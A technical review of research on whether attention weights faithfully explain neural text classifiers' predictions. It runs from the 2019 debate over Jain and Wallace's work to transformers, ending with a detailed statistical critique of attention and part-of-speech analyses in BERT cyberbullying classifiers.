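Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights for each text randomly, 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts with one heavily attended word, the output hardly changed. In one negative film review, the network attended most to "waste", as a reader would expect, but shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006.

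They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha\,\|\,m\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta\,\|\,m\big),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta),$$

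where $\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\|m)=\sum_t\alpha_t\ln(\alpha_t/m_t)$. It is 0 when the weights are identical and about 0.69 when they have no words in common. For a large share of texts, Jain and Wallace found weights close to this maximum. In the film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the probability at 0.01.

The diabetes task was an exception. When a network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing its attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability falls once the network stops attending to them. A slur could similarly signal bullying in a post. Notes without those words had little in particular for the network to attend to.

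With two labels, alternative attention weights are easy to find, as in the toy classifier. Each word contributes a single number, so the new weights only have to sum to 1 and give the same total score. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so many sets of weights will meet both conditions, even if the original set accurately describes what the network did.

### Serrano and Smith: erasing the most attended items

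In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a narrower claim, that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They did not test whether the weights rank the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Without rescaling, the layer's output would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

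The experiments used one topic dataset, Yahoo Answers, and three sets of star-rated reviews, from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Each task had five or ten labels. The networks were not transformers; some computed attention over all the words of a text, while others first combined the words of each sentence and then computed attention over the sentences.

Serrano and Smith first compared removing only the most attended item with removing a random one. The results for recurrent networks with attention over sentences were as follows.

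| Dataset | Only removing the top item changed the label | Only removing a random item changed it | Neither changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 87.7% |

The most attended sentence clearly mattered more than a random one, but removing it usually did not change the predicted label, even though most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer.

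This result doesn't by itself show that attention weights misidentify what the classifier uses. The classifier after the attention layer is linear, so, as in the toy classifier, an item gets credit only if it contributes more per unit of attention than the average for the whole text. In a review with ten equally angry sentences, no sentence does, so erasing the most attended one changes nothing. The classifier used that sentence, but the other nine would have been enough. Serrano and Smith suggest that evidence spread through a document explains part of the result.

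Their stronger evidence comes from removing items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changes. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order and with rankings by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight and by the product of that gradient and the weight. Attention usually beat the random order. But in 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

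Repeated evidence can't explain this, because both orders were tested on the same texts. But the gradient order has a large advantage because it contains information about the predicted label, whereas attention weights are always positive and can be high for evidence against that label. For example, removing a highly attended sentence of praise from a one-star review makes the one-star prediction stronger. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a looser test could count an item as important if it supports any label. The result still matters to anyone who wants to use an attention map to explain why the model predicted a particular label.

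Mixing information between words again made a large difference. In recurrent networks with attention over words, the predicted label often stayed the same until most of the text had been removed. It changed much sooner in networks that mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still in those with no mixing. Without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

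Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation test but objected that, in testing alternative weights, Jain and Wallace had disconnected attention from the part of the network that computes it. A network learns its attention and its word vectors together, so weights chosen separately for each text and inserted after training don't show that any working model would attend that way. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the trained network might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

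Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on the same kind of recurrent network as Jain and Wallace. The simplest replaces learned attention with equal weights for every word. If a network does just as well with equal weights, it is no surprise that its attention weights can be changed without affecting its predictions. This was nearly true of several of Jain and Wallace's tasks. F1 was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights for telling world news from business news, and 0.942 and 0.934 for telling baseball posts from hockey posts. Attention helped more on diabetes (0.775 against 0.706), anemia (0.938 against 0.899) and IMDB (0.902 against 0.879). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news and sports tasks from the later tests and kept SST as a borderline case.

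Another test compared eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. On SST, the attention weights stayed surprisingly similar. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, they varied a lot. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such notes less impressive.

One test takes attention weights from a trained network and uses them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights are larger for useful words, the simpler network should perform better with them. The table shows its F1 score with four kinds of weights.

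| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. So the recurrent network's weights were not arbitrary, even though one could change them without changing its output.

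The alternative network in the last row comes from their remaining test, which trained a complete network to give the original's predictions while attending to different words. This answers their own objection to Jain and Wallace, because the attention comes from a working model that handles every text. On IMDB, one such network had an F1 of 0.906, and its attention differed from the original's by an average divergence of 0.405. But attending differently changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search suggested. In one film review, the search had moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained alternative still gave several words more than a tenth of the weight each.

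Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results show that changing a classifier's attention lowers F1 more when the task depends more on learned attention. A classifier that can do without learned attention can attend to almost any words and still perform well. On IMDB, attention with almost no overlap with the original (a divergence of 0.691) still gave an F1 of 0.888, slightly better than equal weights. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, slightly worse than equal weights.

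The weights from the alternative networks mostly guided the simple network poorly, as the last row of the table shows. This is good evidence for Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion that attention weights learned in ordinary training carry real information about which words are useful. But the simple network's results show only that the attended words are generally informative about the label. They don't show that the recurrent network's own prediction depended on those words, since that network could also get information about them through other positions. The alternative networks predicted well while attending to words that were of little use on their own, so developers can train an accurate classifier to give misleading attention maps.

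Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on these numbers. They argue that people offer attention as *an* explanation, and that an explanation doesn't become false because another exists. Suppose two routes to an office take equally long. A map of the route a commuter took this morning is accurate, even though the other route would have got them there at the same time. Similarly, the network computed one set of weights and used them, whatever other weights would have done.

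This argument is a strong answer to anyone who rejects an attention map as wrong based on the alternative weights alone. It is weaker if someone takes the map to show which words the prediction required. Similarly, a map of the route a commuter took does not show that closing that route would have made the commuter late.

### Whether gradients are the right yardstick

Another objection to the correlation test is that attention need not agree with gradients. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not make this objection, but Jain and Wallace raised it themselves. They wrote that gradients and leave-one-out scores need not be "ground truth", and that how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective. Gradients describe tiny changes, and leave-one-out scores miss repeated evidence, so both can be wrong about a word that attention ranks correctly. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared several methods on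 a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, and argued against judging explanations by whether they agree with each other. If no one knows the right ranking, a low correlation shows only that at least one of the two methods is measuring something else.

Still, a low correlation means that someone who uses an attention map to predict the effect of removing a word will often be wrong, even if that effect is a poor definition of importance.

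Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room*, asked why people argue about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist. Gradients, removal and similar methods track a word's influence through the whole network to the output, while an attention weight describes one step along the way. If the goal is to learn which words a prediction depends on, there needs to be a reason to use attention instead of those methods. Attention weights take little computation to obtain, but this is a modest advantage because a gradient takes only one backward pass through the network. There is a better case for studying attention when the question is about attention itself, such as how a particular head links verbs with their objects.

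### What carries over to transformers

The evidence from 2019 came almost entirely from networks with one attention layer at the end. Transformers differ in ways that could make attention a better or worse explanation of their predictions. They have many heads, so a single attention map is less likely to be complete. They also mix information between words at every layer, and this mixing seemed to weaken attention as an explanation in the older networks.

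Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a case simple enough to analyze exactly. Their classifier has several heads and takes its decision at [CLS], like BERT, but it has only one layer and leaves out the connections that add each token's old vector to its new one. Consider one head. Let $w$ be its output weights, $q$ the query at [CLS], $d$ the length of that query, and $W_k$ and $W_v$ the matrices that turn a token's vector $e_t$ into its key and value. As before, $c_t$ is what a unit of attention on token $t$ adds to the score $s$. For any token except [CLS], differentiating the score gives

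$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_t}=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{T}w+(c_t-s)\,\frac{W_k^{T}q}{\sqrt d}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the token contributes. The second is the effect of changing how much attention it draws, which matters only if the token's contribution differs from the average for the text. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so in this model a token needs high attention to have a large effect, and a token without attention has no effect. But a token with high attention may still have a small effect, and effects from different heads can cancel when the classifier averages them. In BERT, a word can have a large effect without high attention in the last layer, because information about it can reach [CLS] through another token's position or through an earlier layer.

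Lopardo and colleagues also show a sentiment example in which every method gives the word "questionable" a high score. Only attention ranks "popular" first, and only LIME and gradient times input show that some words count against the label. They conclude that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention weights, and side with Bastings and Filippova. For this model, the mathematics clearly supports the part of their conclusion that attention weights leave out information, because a weight contains neither the sign nor the size of a token's contribution.

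The evidence for attention looks much stronger in Amini and Kosseim (2025), *From Posts to Predictions*, a study of mental-health risk on Reddit. A BERT-type model called DisorBERT turns each of a user's posts into one vector. A separate attention layer then computes a weighted average of these vectors, which a classifier uses to predict whether the user is at risk. F1 scores ranged from 0.762 to 0.976 across tests on depression, anorexia, self-harm and pathological gambling.

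For each user the model classified as at risk, the researchers removed the most attended posts one by one until the prediction changed. The median share of posts they had to remove was 1.0% for depression, 1.6% for self-harm, 3.2% for anorexia and 11.3% for gambling. Users classified as not at risk never changed category. The researchers don't report how many posts they would have had to remove in random order, but if only a few posts show signs of risk, removing 1 or 2% at random would usually miss them. These results are fairly good evidence that the predictions depended on the attended posts.

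However, it provides little evidence about attention inside BERT. The model encodes each post separately, so no information passes between posts before the attention layer. In this respect it resembles the networks where Serrano and Smith found attention most reliable. The weights show which posts mattered, but not which words within them.

Amini and Kosseim also trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention, and scored faithfulness as

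$$\text{AtteFa}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\left(\frac{|y_a^i-y_b^i|\;\mathrm{JSD}_{\max}}{\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_a^i,\alpha_b^i)},\,1\right),$$

where $y_b^i$ and $y_a^i$ are the predictions of the original and the imitator for user $i$, and $\alpha_b^i$ and $\alpha_a^i$ are their attention weights. The score is high if changing the attention forces the predictions to change. It was close to 0.5 in seven of eight runs and 0.73 in the other, which Amini and Kosseim interpret as a high degree of faithfulness.

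This part of Amini and Kosseim's evidence is much weaker than the removal test. The imitators' predictions differed from the originals by about 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 5 to 10% of the test users were at risk, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero, whatever it attended to, would probably have come much closer, and the imitators had therefore failed to imitate the originals. A high score of this kind can mean either that no good alternative exists or that the training did not find one. Amini and Kosseim also used the test data to choose when to stop training, which makes both their classification and faithfulness results less certain.

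### Changing attention in generative models

More recently, Dangal and Shakya tried to improve small models that generate text by adding attention to function words and punctuation, but this mostly failed. Replacing the words themselves had clearer effects. In OPT-1.3B, replacing earlier prepositions with line breaks harmed the prediction of a later word more than replacing the same number of random content words did, at 16 of the 21 distances tested. The size of these effects varied by up to a factor of two between repeated runs, but the contrast fits the older results in that how much a model depends on a token is separate from how much attention the token gets.

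Another experiment tested whether average attention predicts how well a model retrieves a fact. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names. A trial succeeded if the model ranked the correct name above the other three, which happens 25% of the time by chance. When the fact was 10 tokens back, LLaMA-1B succeeded in 35.5% of trials and OPT-1.3B in 36.0%. At 80 tokens, LLaMA-1B succeeded in 58.5% and OPT-1.3B in 84.0%.

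Attention falls off more slowly with distance in OPT than in LLaMA, so OPT's better performance at long distances is what would be expected from their attention weights. Dangal and Shakya seem to be mistaken in regarding it as the opposite. It is harder to explain by attention why both models retrieved facts better at greater distances, where average attention is lower. However, that result is hard to interpret, because moving the fact further away also changed its distance from the competing facts.

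*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases in which a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases in which it used the word anyway. Among the words the model was most inclined to use, average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both failures and successes. Average attention to the forbidden word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Average attention therefore did not reveal what in the network separated the two outcomes. These are averages over all the heads, so a few heads could still have behaved differently.

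None of these experiments directly tests a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Dangal and Shakya added attention only to function words and punctuation, so their results are weak evidence about attention to other words. Still, the results and the mathematics together give no reason to think that transformers avoid the problems of the older networks.

### What an explanation has to do

The two sides of the 2019 dispute agree on a good deal, but they disagree about the standard an explanation must meet. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and warned researchers against treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

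Jain and Wallace take an attention map to mean that the model chose its label because of the words with high weights. They say we can't conclude this if attending to other words would have given the same label. If a model has several good explanations for a prediction, they would want it to provide all of them, though they allow that others may be content with one that is sufficient.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that "explanation" has more than one accepted meaning. If it means a plausible account that helps a person make sense of a decision, it doesn't matter that alternatives exist, and the right test is to ask people. If it means an understanding of how inputs lead to outputs, they agree that it makes sense to demand a unique explanation, which is why they built their own alternative networks. Partial transparency lies between these two meanings. The weights are part of the computation,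 so we learn something about it by seeing them.

Later researchers have often adopted the weaker standard and added a check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, repeats the argument that attention is *an* explanation, then removes the most attended sentences of a legal case to see whether the predicted statutes change. This is a sensible compromise, because the removal test gives evidence of whether the prediction depends on those sentences, which the weights alone do not.

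The right standard depends on how the reader will use the map. A moderator looking for the worst line in a long thread needs a map that usually highlights it, and an alternative map that highlights other lines does no harm. A user who asks which words got their account suspended for bullying needs to know what would have happened without those words. An attention map doesn't contain that information, so the platform would have to run the classifier again on the post with those words removed.

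## Cyberbullying classifiers: the main case

Elsafoury et al. and Verma et al. compared attention weights with other word scores in classifiers of online abuse. Both concluded that attention does not explain the predictions, and that the classifiers rely more on the syntax of posts than on features of bullying. Reasonable evidence supports the first conclusion. The second is much less secure, because a word's grammatical category is a poor indicator of whether it helps identify bullying.

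### Five datasets of abuse

Elsafoury and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on five datasets. Two contain tweets, one labelled for sexism and the other for racism. A third contains social media comments from the data-science site Kaggle, labelled for insults. The last two contain comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, one labelled for aggression and the other for toxicity. For comparison, they trained two recurrent networks on each dataset.

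| Dataset | Posts | Abusive | Average words | BERT F1 | Best recurrent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, insults | 7,425 | 35% | 25 | 0.768 | 0.653 |
| Twitter, sexism | 14,742 | 23% | 15 | 0.760 | 0.657 |
| Twitter, racism | 13,349 | 15% | 15 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Wikipedia, aggression | 114,649 | 13% | 75 | 0.753 | 0.711 |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | 157,671 | 10% | 74 | 0.786 | 0.737 |

BERT did better on all five, but it was also given more of each text. Elsafoury and colleagues removed punctuation and common English words, except pronouns such as "you" and "they", from the recurrent networks' input. BERT's input kept its punctuation, auxiliaries and determiners, which they later identified as the kinds of token most important to BERT. Training BERT on the stripped text would have been a good test of their conclusion. If it had still done better, function words and punctuation could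 hardly have been the reason.

None of the five labels means bullying in the usual sense. Verma and colleagues define cyberbullying as repeated hostile behaviour meant to hurt or embarrass someone, and they criticise the use of hate-speech and personal-attack data to study it. Elsafoury's doctoral thesis, *Darkness Cannot Drive Out Darkness* (2023), presents the same results as findings about hate speech. It keeps the same list of word classes that ought to matter, although racist tweets and personal insults may use different kinds of words.

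### Attention against Integrated Gradients

Elsafoury and colleagues compared attention in BERT before and after fine-tuning, using the five words that a simple word-frequency model associated most with sexist tweets. In the last layers, these words received much higher average attention after fine-tuning. The pattern was similar on the other datasets and when they chose the words by gradient-based scores. Attention therefore responds to words associated with the label. Higher attention doesn't prove greater influence, but the result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuned BERT makes little use of such words.

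They then tested whether attention agrees with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a neutral baseline and the actual text. They drew 1,000 posts from each test set and scored every token by the absolute value of its Integrated Gradients score and by its mean attention over all heads in layers 9 to 12. They averaged each score over all occurrences of the same token, so each distinct token, or type, contributed one pair of numbers. The Pearson correlations between the two averages were as follows.

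| Dataset | Types | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, insults | 4,452 | 0.171 | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | 4,524 | 0.163 | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia, aggression | 4,457 | 0.125 | 1.6% |
| Twitter, sexism | 3,878 | 0.108 | 1.2% |
| Twitter, racism | 3,991 | 0.056 | 0.3% |

The last column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score accounted for by a straight-line relationship with the other.

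Elsafoury and colleagues described this as no linear correlation, and on their conference poster as no positive correlation. Taken literally, both descriptions are wrong, since all five correlations are positive. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation over about 4,000 independent types would fall within 0.03 of zero about 95% of the time. Types from the same posts aren't fully independent, so this range is somewhat too narrow, but 0.171 is still far outside it.

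In practice, though, the relationship is very weak. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.171 would mean that, of two random types, the one with the higher average attention also had the higher Integrated Gradients score about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. Their conclusion holds to this extent, provided that it concerns types and not words in particular posts.

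### What averaging by type leaves out

The same word can matter in one post and not in another. Suppose "you" and "dog" each score 0.5 on both attention and importance in "you dog", but "dog" scores 0.1 on both in "walk the dog", and "you" scores 0.1 on both in "thank you". Attention equals importance in all four cases. But each word averages 0.3 on both scores, so the averages don't vary between words and can't show a correlation.

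Averaging by type also counts a word that appears once as much as a word that appears hundreds of times. A thousand tweets of 15 words contain about 15,000 words, or roughly four for each of the 3,878 types in the sexism sample. Since a few common words make up a large share of any text, many types must have appeared only once or twice. Their averages are noisy, which biases the correlation towards zero.

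Post length may have had the opposite effect. Attention weights and Integrated Gradients scores each have a fixed total, so the average word gets a larger share in a short post. Types that occur mostly in short posts may therefore score higher on both measures, even if attention is unrelated to importance within any post.

We can't tell from the published numbers which of these effects was larger. Computing a rank correlation within each post and then averaging over posts would avoid the problems with types and length. It would also come closer to what people want from an attention map, which is to know what mattered in a particular post.

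### Scores by part of speech

The claim about syntax comes from a different analysis, in which Elsafoury and colleagues used spaCy to label each token's part of speech and averaged the absolute Integrated Gradients scores for each category. They reasoned that if a classifier had learned about bullying, nouns, adjectives, adverbs, proper nouns and pronouns would score highest, with a similar pattern in every dataset. If it had what they call syntactical bias, punctuation, auxiliaries, determiners and adpositions (mostly prepositions) would score highest, with patterns that differ between domains.

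The highest scores went to auxiliaries, punctuation, determiners, adpositions and pronouns. They concluded that BERT relies on syntactic biases in the datasets rather than on features related to bullying. This conclusion has better support than one drawn from attention weights alone, because the scores follow a word's influence through to the output. But their list of bullying features includes pronouns, which they call the most informative of the five categories, so the result is mixed even by their own criteria.

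A more serious problem is that an average over all nouns is a poor measure of how much the classifier uses abusive nouns. Most nouns in any post are ordinary words such as "game" or "Monday". If a share $p$ of the nouns are insults, the average score for nouns is

$$\bar m_{\text{noun}}=p\,m_{\text{insult}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{other}}.$$

Say that 5% of nouns are insults with a score of 0.80, and the others score 0.05. The average is then

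$$0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.05=0.0875.$$

If every auxiliary scores 0.10, auxiliaries rank above nouns, although an insult matters eight times as much as any auxiliary. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because nouns are a large and varied category, while English has only a few auxiliaries, all of them common. A better check would compare auxiliaries with insults directly, or count how often each category supplies the highest-scoring word in a post.

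Absolute values also can't distinguish a category that consistently favours one label from one whose effects vary in direction. If "the" pushes the prediction slightly towards abuse in half the posts and equally far away from it in the other half, its signed scores average zero but its absolute scores don't. Random error in the scores likewise cancels out in the signed average but not in the absolute one.

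Elsafoury and colleagues also did not compare their results with those from another task, though they could have done so with the same code and a different set of labels. Auxiliaries and punctuation might get high scores in a BERT classifier of news topics too. If so, the ranking would reflect BERT or the scoring method rather than anything specific to abuse.

### Function words can carry the task

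Even if the classifier does depend heavily on function words, it may be right to. Consider three short posts:

- "you are an idiot"
- "i am an idiot"
- "you are not an idiot"

The only content word in each post is "idiot". An annotator would call the first post an insult and probably neither of the others. A classifier has to use the function words to tell the posts apart, so a good classifier should give some of those words high importance scores.

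Auxiliaries are especially useful here because they often connect an insult to its target. Elsafoury and colleagues also made them more common by expanding contractions such as "you're" to "you are" when preparing the text. Determiners can also be useful, particularly for detecting racism and sexism, where sweeping statements often begin with "all" or "these" followed by the name of a group. The post that Eilertsen and colleagues discuss includes the hostile phrase "go back to where you came from", which has no nouns, adjectives or obviously negative words.

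A classifier can also misuse function words. People often address the person they are insulting, so "you are" may be more common in the abusive training posts. A classifier that learned only this would flag "you are right about the date". Integrated Gradients gives "are" a single importance score, which could be high both in this classifier and in one that correctly uses "are" to link "you" with "idiot", so a high score doesn't show how the classifier uses the word.

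Developers could tell them apart by changing the text. Replacing "idiot" with "expert" in "you are an idiot" should stop the classifier from predicting abuse. If it still flags the post, it is using "you are" as a shortcut. Replacing "you are" with "i am" should also lower the score. Developers could write a few hundred such pairs in an afternoon, and the results would be better evidence of whether BERT has learned to recognise an insult than any ranking of grammatical categories.

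Punctuation is a more plausible shortcut than auxiliaries, although repeated exclamation marks can signal anger. The high scores for punctuation justify testing the classifier with punctuation removed or changed, which Elsafoury and colleagues did not do.

### Whether the datasets differ

Elsafoury and colleagues tested the other half of their prediction by comparing the part-of-speech scores of each pair of datasets with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no systematic difference. They treated p-values below 0.05 as evidence of a difference.

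| | Twitter, racism | Twitter, sexism | Wikipedia, aggression | Wikipedia, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, insults | 0.845 | 0.556 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Twitter, racism | | 0.921 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| Twitter, sexism | | | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wikipedia, aggression | | | | 0.064 |

They suggest that datasets from the same domain show no difference because they share a domain, and that the others differ because their domains do. But a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two datasets are alike. With one pair of scores for each part of speech, the test has few data points and could easily miss a real difference. The two Wikipedia datasets count as similar at 0.064, while Wikipedia toxicity and Twitter racism count as different at 0.048, a very small gap on which to base opposite conclusions. The Kaggle comments are also hard to place, because their p-values with the tweets are high even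 though they come from a different dataset collection.

The test checks whether one dataset's scores tend to be higher than the other's, not whether their patterns match. Suppose four parts of speech score 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 in one dataset and 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 in another. The rankings are opposite, but the differences are 0.8, −0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, which balance, so the p-value is 1.

Conversely, two datasets could have the same ranking and a very low p-value because one has lower scores throughout. This may have happened with Wikipedia. Elsafoury and colleagues rescaled the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, so a single extreme value could push all the others down. They attribute the low Wikipedia scores for determiners and punctuation to noise, such as "anti-white.the", where words and punctuation run together. If they are right, the difference partly reflects how well the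 software split and labelled the text rather than what BERT learned from it.

A real difference between datasets would not show syntactic bias either. A classifier of sexist tweets and a classifier of aggressive Wikipedia comments should rely on somewhat different words, because the tasks differ.

### From biased datasets to biased pretraining

Elsafoury and colleagues are fairly cautious about generalisation in their 2021 paper, writing that BERT's reliance on syntactic biases "might lead to some limitations" on new kinds of text. They had five datasets but did not train a classifier on one and test it on another. The different labels would have complicated such a test, since a racism classifier is not trained to flag sexist tweets, but the two Wikipedia datasets and the Kaggle insults are similar enough to try it.

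The later claims are stronger. In her thesis, Elsafoury attributes the syntactic bias to pretraining and concludes that it explains BERT's performance. *Thesis Distillation* (Elsafoury, 2023), a short summary of the thesis, repeats these claims. The evidence is the same correlations, part-of-speech scores and p-values, which don't separate what BERT learned in pretraining from what it learned in fine-tuning. That would require changing the pretraining and keeping everything else the same, or at least measuring the bias in several models and checking whether the more biased ones perform differently.

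Elsafoury did run the second kind of test for social bias, such as associations between race and negative traits. She measured social bias in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and correlated it with their F1 scores on the five datasets. By one measure of racial bias, the correlation was −0.993 for sexist tweets and 0.764 for racist tweets. With only three models, even −0.993 is not statistically significant, and she called the results inconclusive. The claim about syntactic bias had no comparable test, so it should count as a hypothesis about why BERT performs well. The thesis summary also warns that the findings might not carry over to other models or datasets.

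### Seven datasets labelled for bullying

Verma and colleagues wanted to repeat this kind of analysis on data that people had labelled specifically for cyberbullying. They found seven such datasets in English and combined them into four groups.

| Group | Sources | Sentences | Bullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer sites | ASK.fm, Formspring | 139,500 | 5.6% |
| User comments | Instagram, Vine | 110,323 | 36.5% |
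| Twitter | two collections of tweets | 13,974 | 5.6% |
| Gaming forums | World of Warcraft, League of Legends | 34,229 | 2.3% |

They fine-tuned BERT-base and HateBERT on each group. HateBERT is a BERT model further pretrained on comments from communities that Reddit had banned. HateBERT had the higher F1 for bullying in every group: 0.73 against BERT-base's 0.62 on question-and-answer sites, 0.68 against 0.65 on user comments, 0.78 against 0.75 on Twitter, and 0.74 against 0.68 on gaming forums.

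These scores are hard to reconcile with the data. BERT's F1 on Twitter was 0.75 for bullying and 0.79 for everything else. Verma and colleagues report that they left the test sets unbalanced, but if 5.6% of test posts were bullying, an F1 of 0.75 for bullying would mean an F1 of about 0.98 or higher for everything else. Both published scores are possible only if at least a third of the test posts were bullying. Either the test set was more balanced than the paper describes, or they calculated the scores in some other way. The comparison between BERT and HateBERT may still be fair, but the scores are a poor guide to how either model would do on a platform where bullying is rare.

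Verma and colleagues used a tenth of each test set for the attention analysis. They again compared mean attention with Integrated Gradients, this time separately for bullying and other posts. For BERT, the correlations ranged from 0.004 for bullying posts on question-and-answer sites to 0.19 on Twitter. For HateBERT, they ranged from 0.013 for bullying posts among user comments to 0.120 for bullying posts on gaming forums. Elsafoury and colleagues found a similar range, but Verma and colleagues used different data and labels that better fit the task. This supports the view that mean attention and Integrated Gradients agree very little in these classifiers.

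Verma and colleagues also argue that the disagreement is especially informative for HateBERT on Twitter, which had the best F1 but a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.08. It is unclear why a high F1 would make the disagreement more informative, since a model can become more accurate without its attention getting closer to another set of word scores.

### Attention by layer and by word

Verma and colleagues then looked at attention layer by layer in two of the classifiers, BERT on Twitter and HateBERT on gaming forums. They expected nouns, adjectives and pronouns to stand out, but adjectives had mean weights of only 0.051 to 0.062. In bullying posts, BERT gave verbs a mean weight of 0.10 at layer 6 and 0.09 at layer 12, and gave nouns 0.051. In HateBERT, the mean weight for nouns started at 0.14 and fell to 0.074 by the last two layers. Auxiliaries, determiners and other function words had higher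 weights than nouns, verbs and adjectives at almost every layer, in both bullying and non-bullying posts.

Proper nouns are a partial exception that supports the original expectation. Both models gave them much more attention in bullying posts than in other posts, where their weight in HateBERT was only 0.051. Bullying often names its victim, so the models may have learned something relevant. But the result is hard to interpret because Verma and colleagues had removed user mentions and replaced names and places with placeholders such as "location". They don't discuss their results for pronouns, the category that most often identifies a target.

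The samples were small, with 140 tweets and 342 gaming posts. If bullying was as common in them as in the full datasets, each sample had only about eight bullying posts, too few for reliable averages by part of speech. The odd F1 scores suggest that there may have been more, but the paper gives no count.

To test their hypothesis that negative words get more attention than positive ones, they compared "stupid" and three swear words with "like", "cute", "pretty" and "truth". "Pretty" got about as much attention as two of the swear words at every layer, so they concluded that the hypothesis was false. Eight words is a small sample, and two of them are ambiguous. "Pretty" is often an intensifier, as in "pretty stupid", and "like" is often a preposition. A positive word can also be good evidence that a post is not bullying, so there is no strong reason to expect a competent classifier to ignore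 it.

From these results, Verma and colleagues conclude that a transformer fine-tuned on cyberbullying relies more on syntactic features of the text. This conflicts with their other main result, that attention is a poor guide to the model's decisions. If that is right, high attention on determiners can't show that the decisions depend on determiners. Much of it may be spare attention, like the weight on separators. The part-of-speech result still describes where attention goes, and their more cautious statement, that attention weights "cannot completely account for" the model's decisions, is well supported.

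HateBERT offers a small piece of evidence about pretraining that the thesis lacks. Its further training on abusive text improved F1 in all four groups, but function words still had higher attention than most content words in the gaming classifier, so better detection didn't require a more sensible-looking attention map.

### Trained on one platform, tested on another

A companion paper, *Benchmarking Language Models for Cyberbullying Identification and Classification from Social-media texts* (Verma, Milosevic and colleagues, 2022), reports the comparison missing from the 2021 study. The researchers left out the gaming forums, trained classifiers on each of the three other platform groups, and tested them on all three. The table gives F1 averaged over the two labels.

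| Model | Trained on | User comments | Question-and-answer | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | User comments | **0.71** | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| BERT | Question-and-answer | 0.49 | **0.65** | 0.59 |
| BERT | Twitter | 0.53 | 0.62 | **0.77** |
| HateBERT | User comments | **0.76** | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HateBERT | Question-and-answer | 0.69 | **0.73** | 0.63 |
| HateBERT | Twitter | 0.68 | 0.67 | **0.81** |

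The worry about generalisation was reasonable, because classifiers trained on other platforms always did worse than the one trained on the test platform. Averaged over the whole table, BERT scored 0.71 on the platform it was trained on and 0.56 on the others, while HateBERT scored 0.77 and 0.66.

The cause of the losses is still unknown. The companion paper also tested a two-way recurrent network, whose score fell from 0.68 to 0.54, and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.48. The support vector machine used weighted word counts and had no attention. Losses of this size are therefore not unique to transformers. Differences in vocabulary, in how common bullying is, or in how the annotators understood it could all have contributed, and nobody checked whether function words did.

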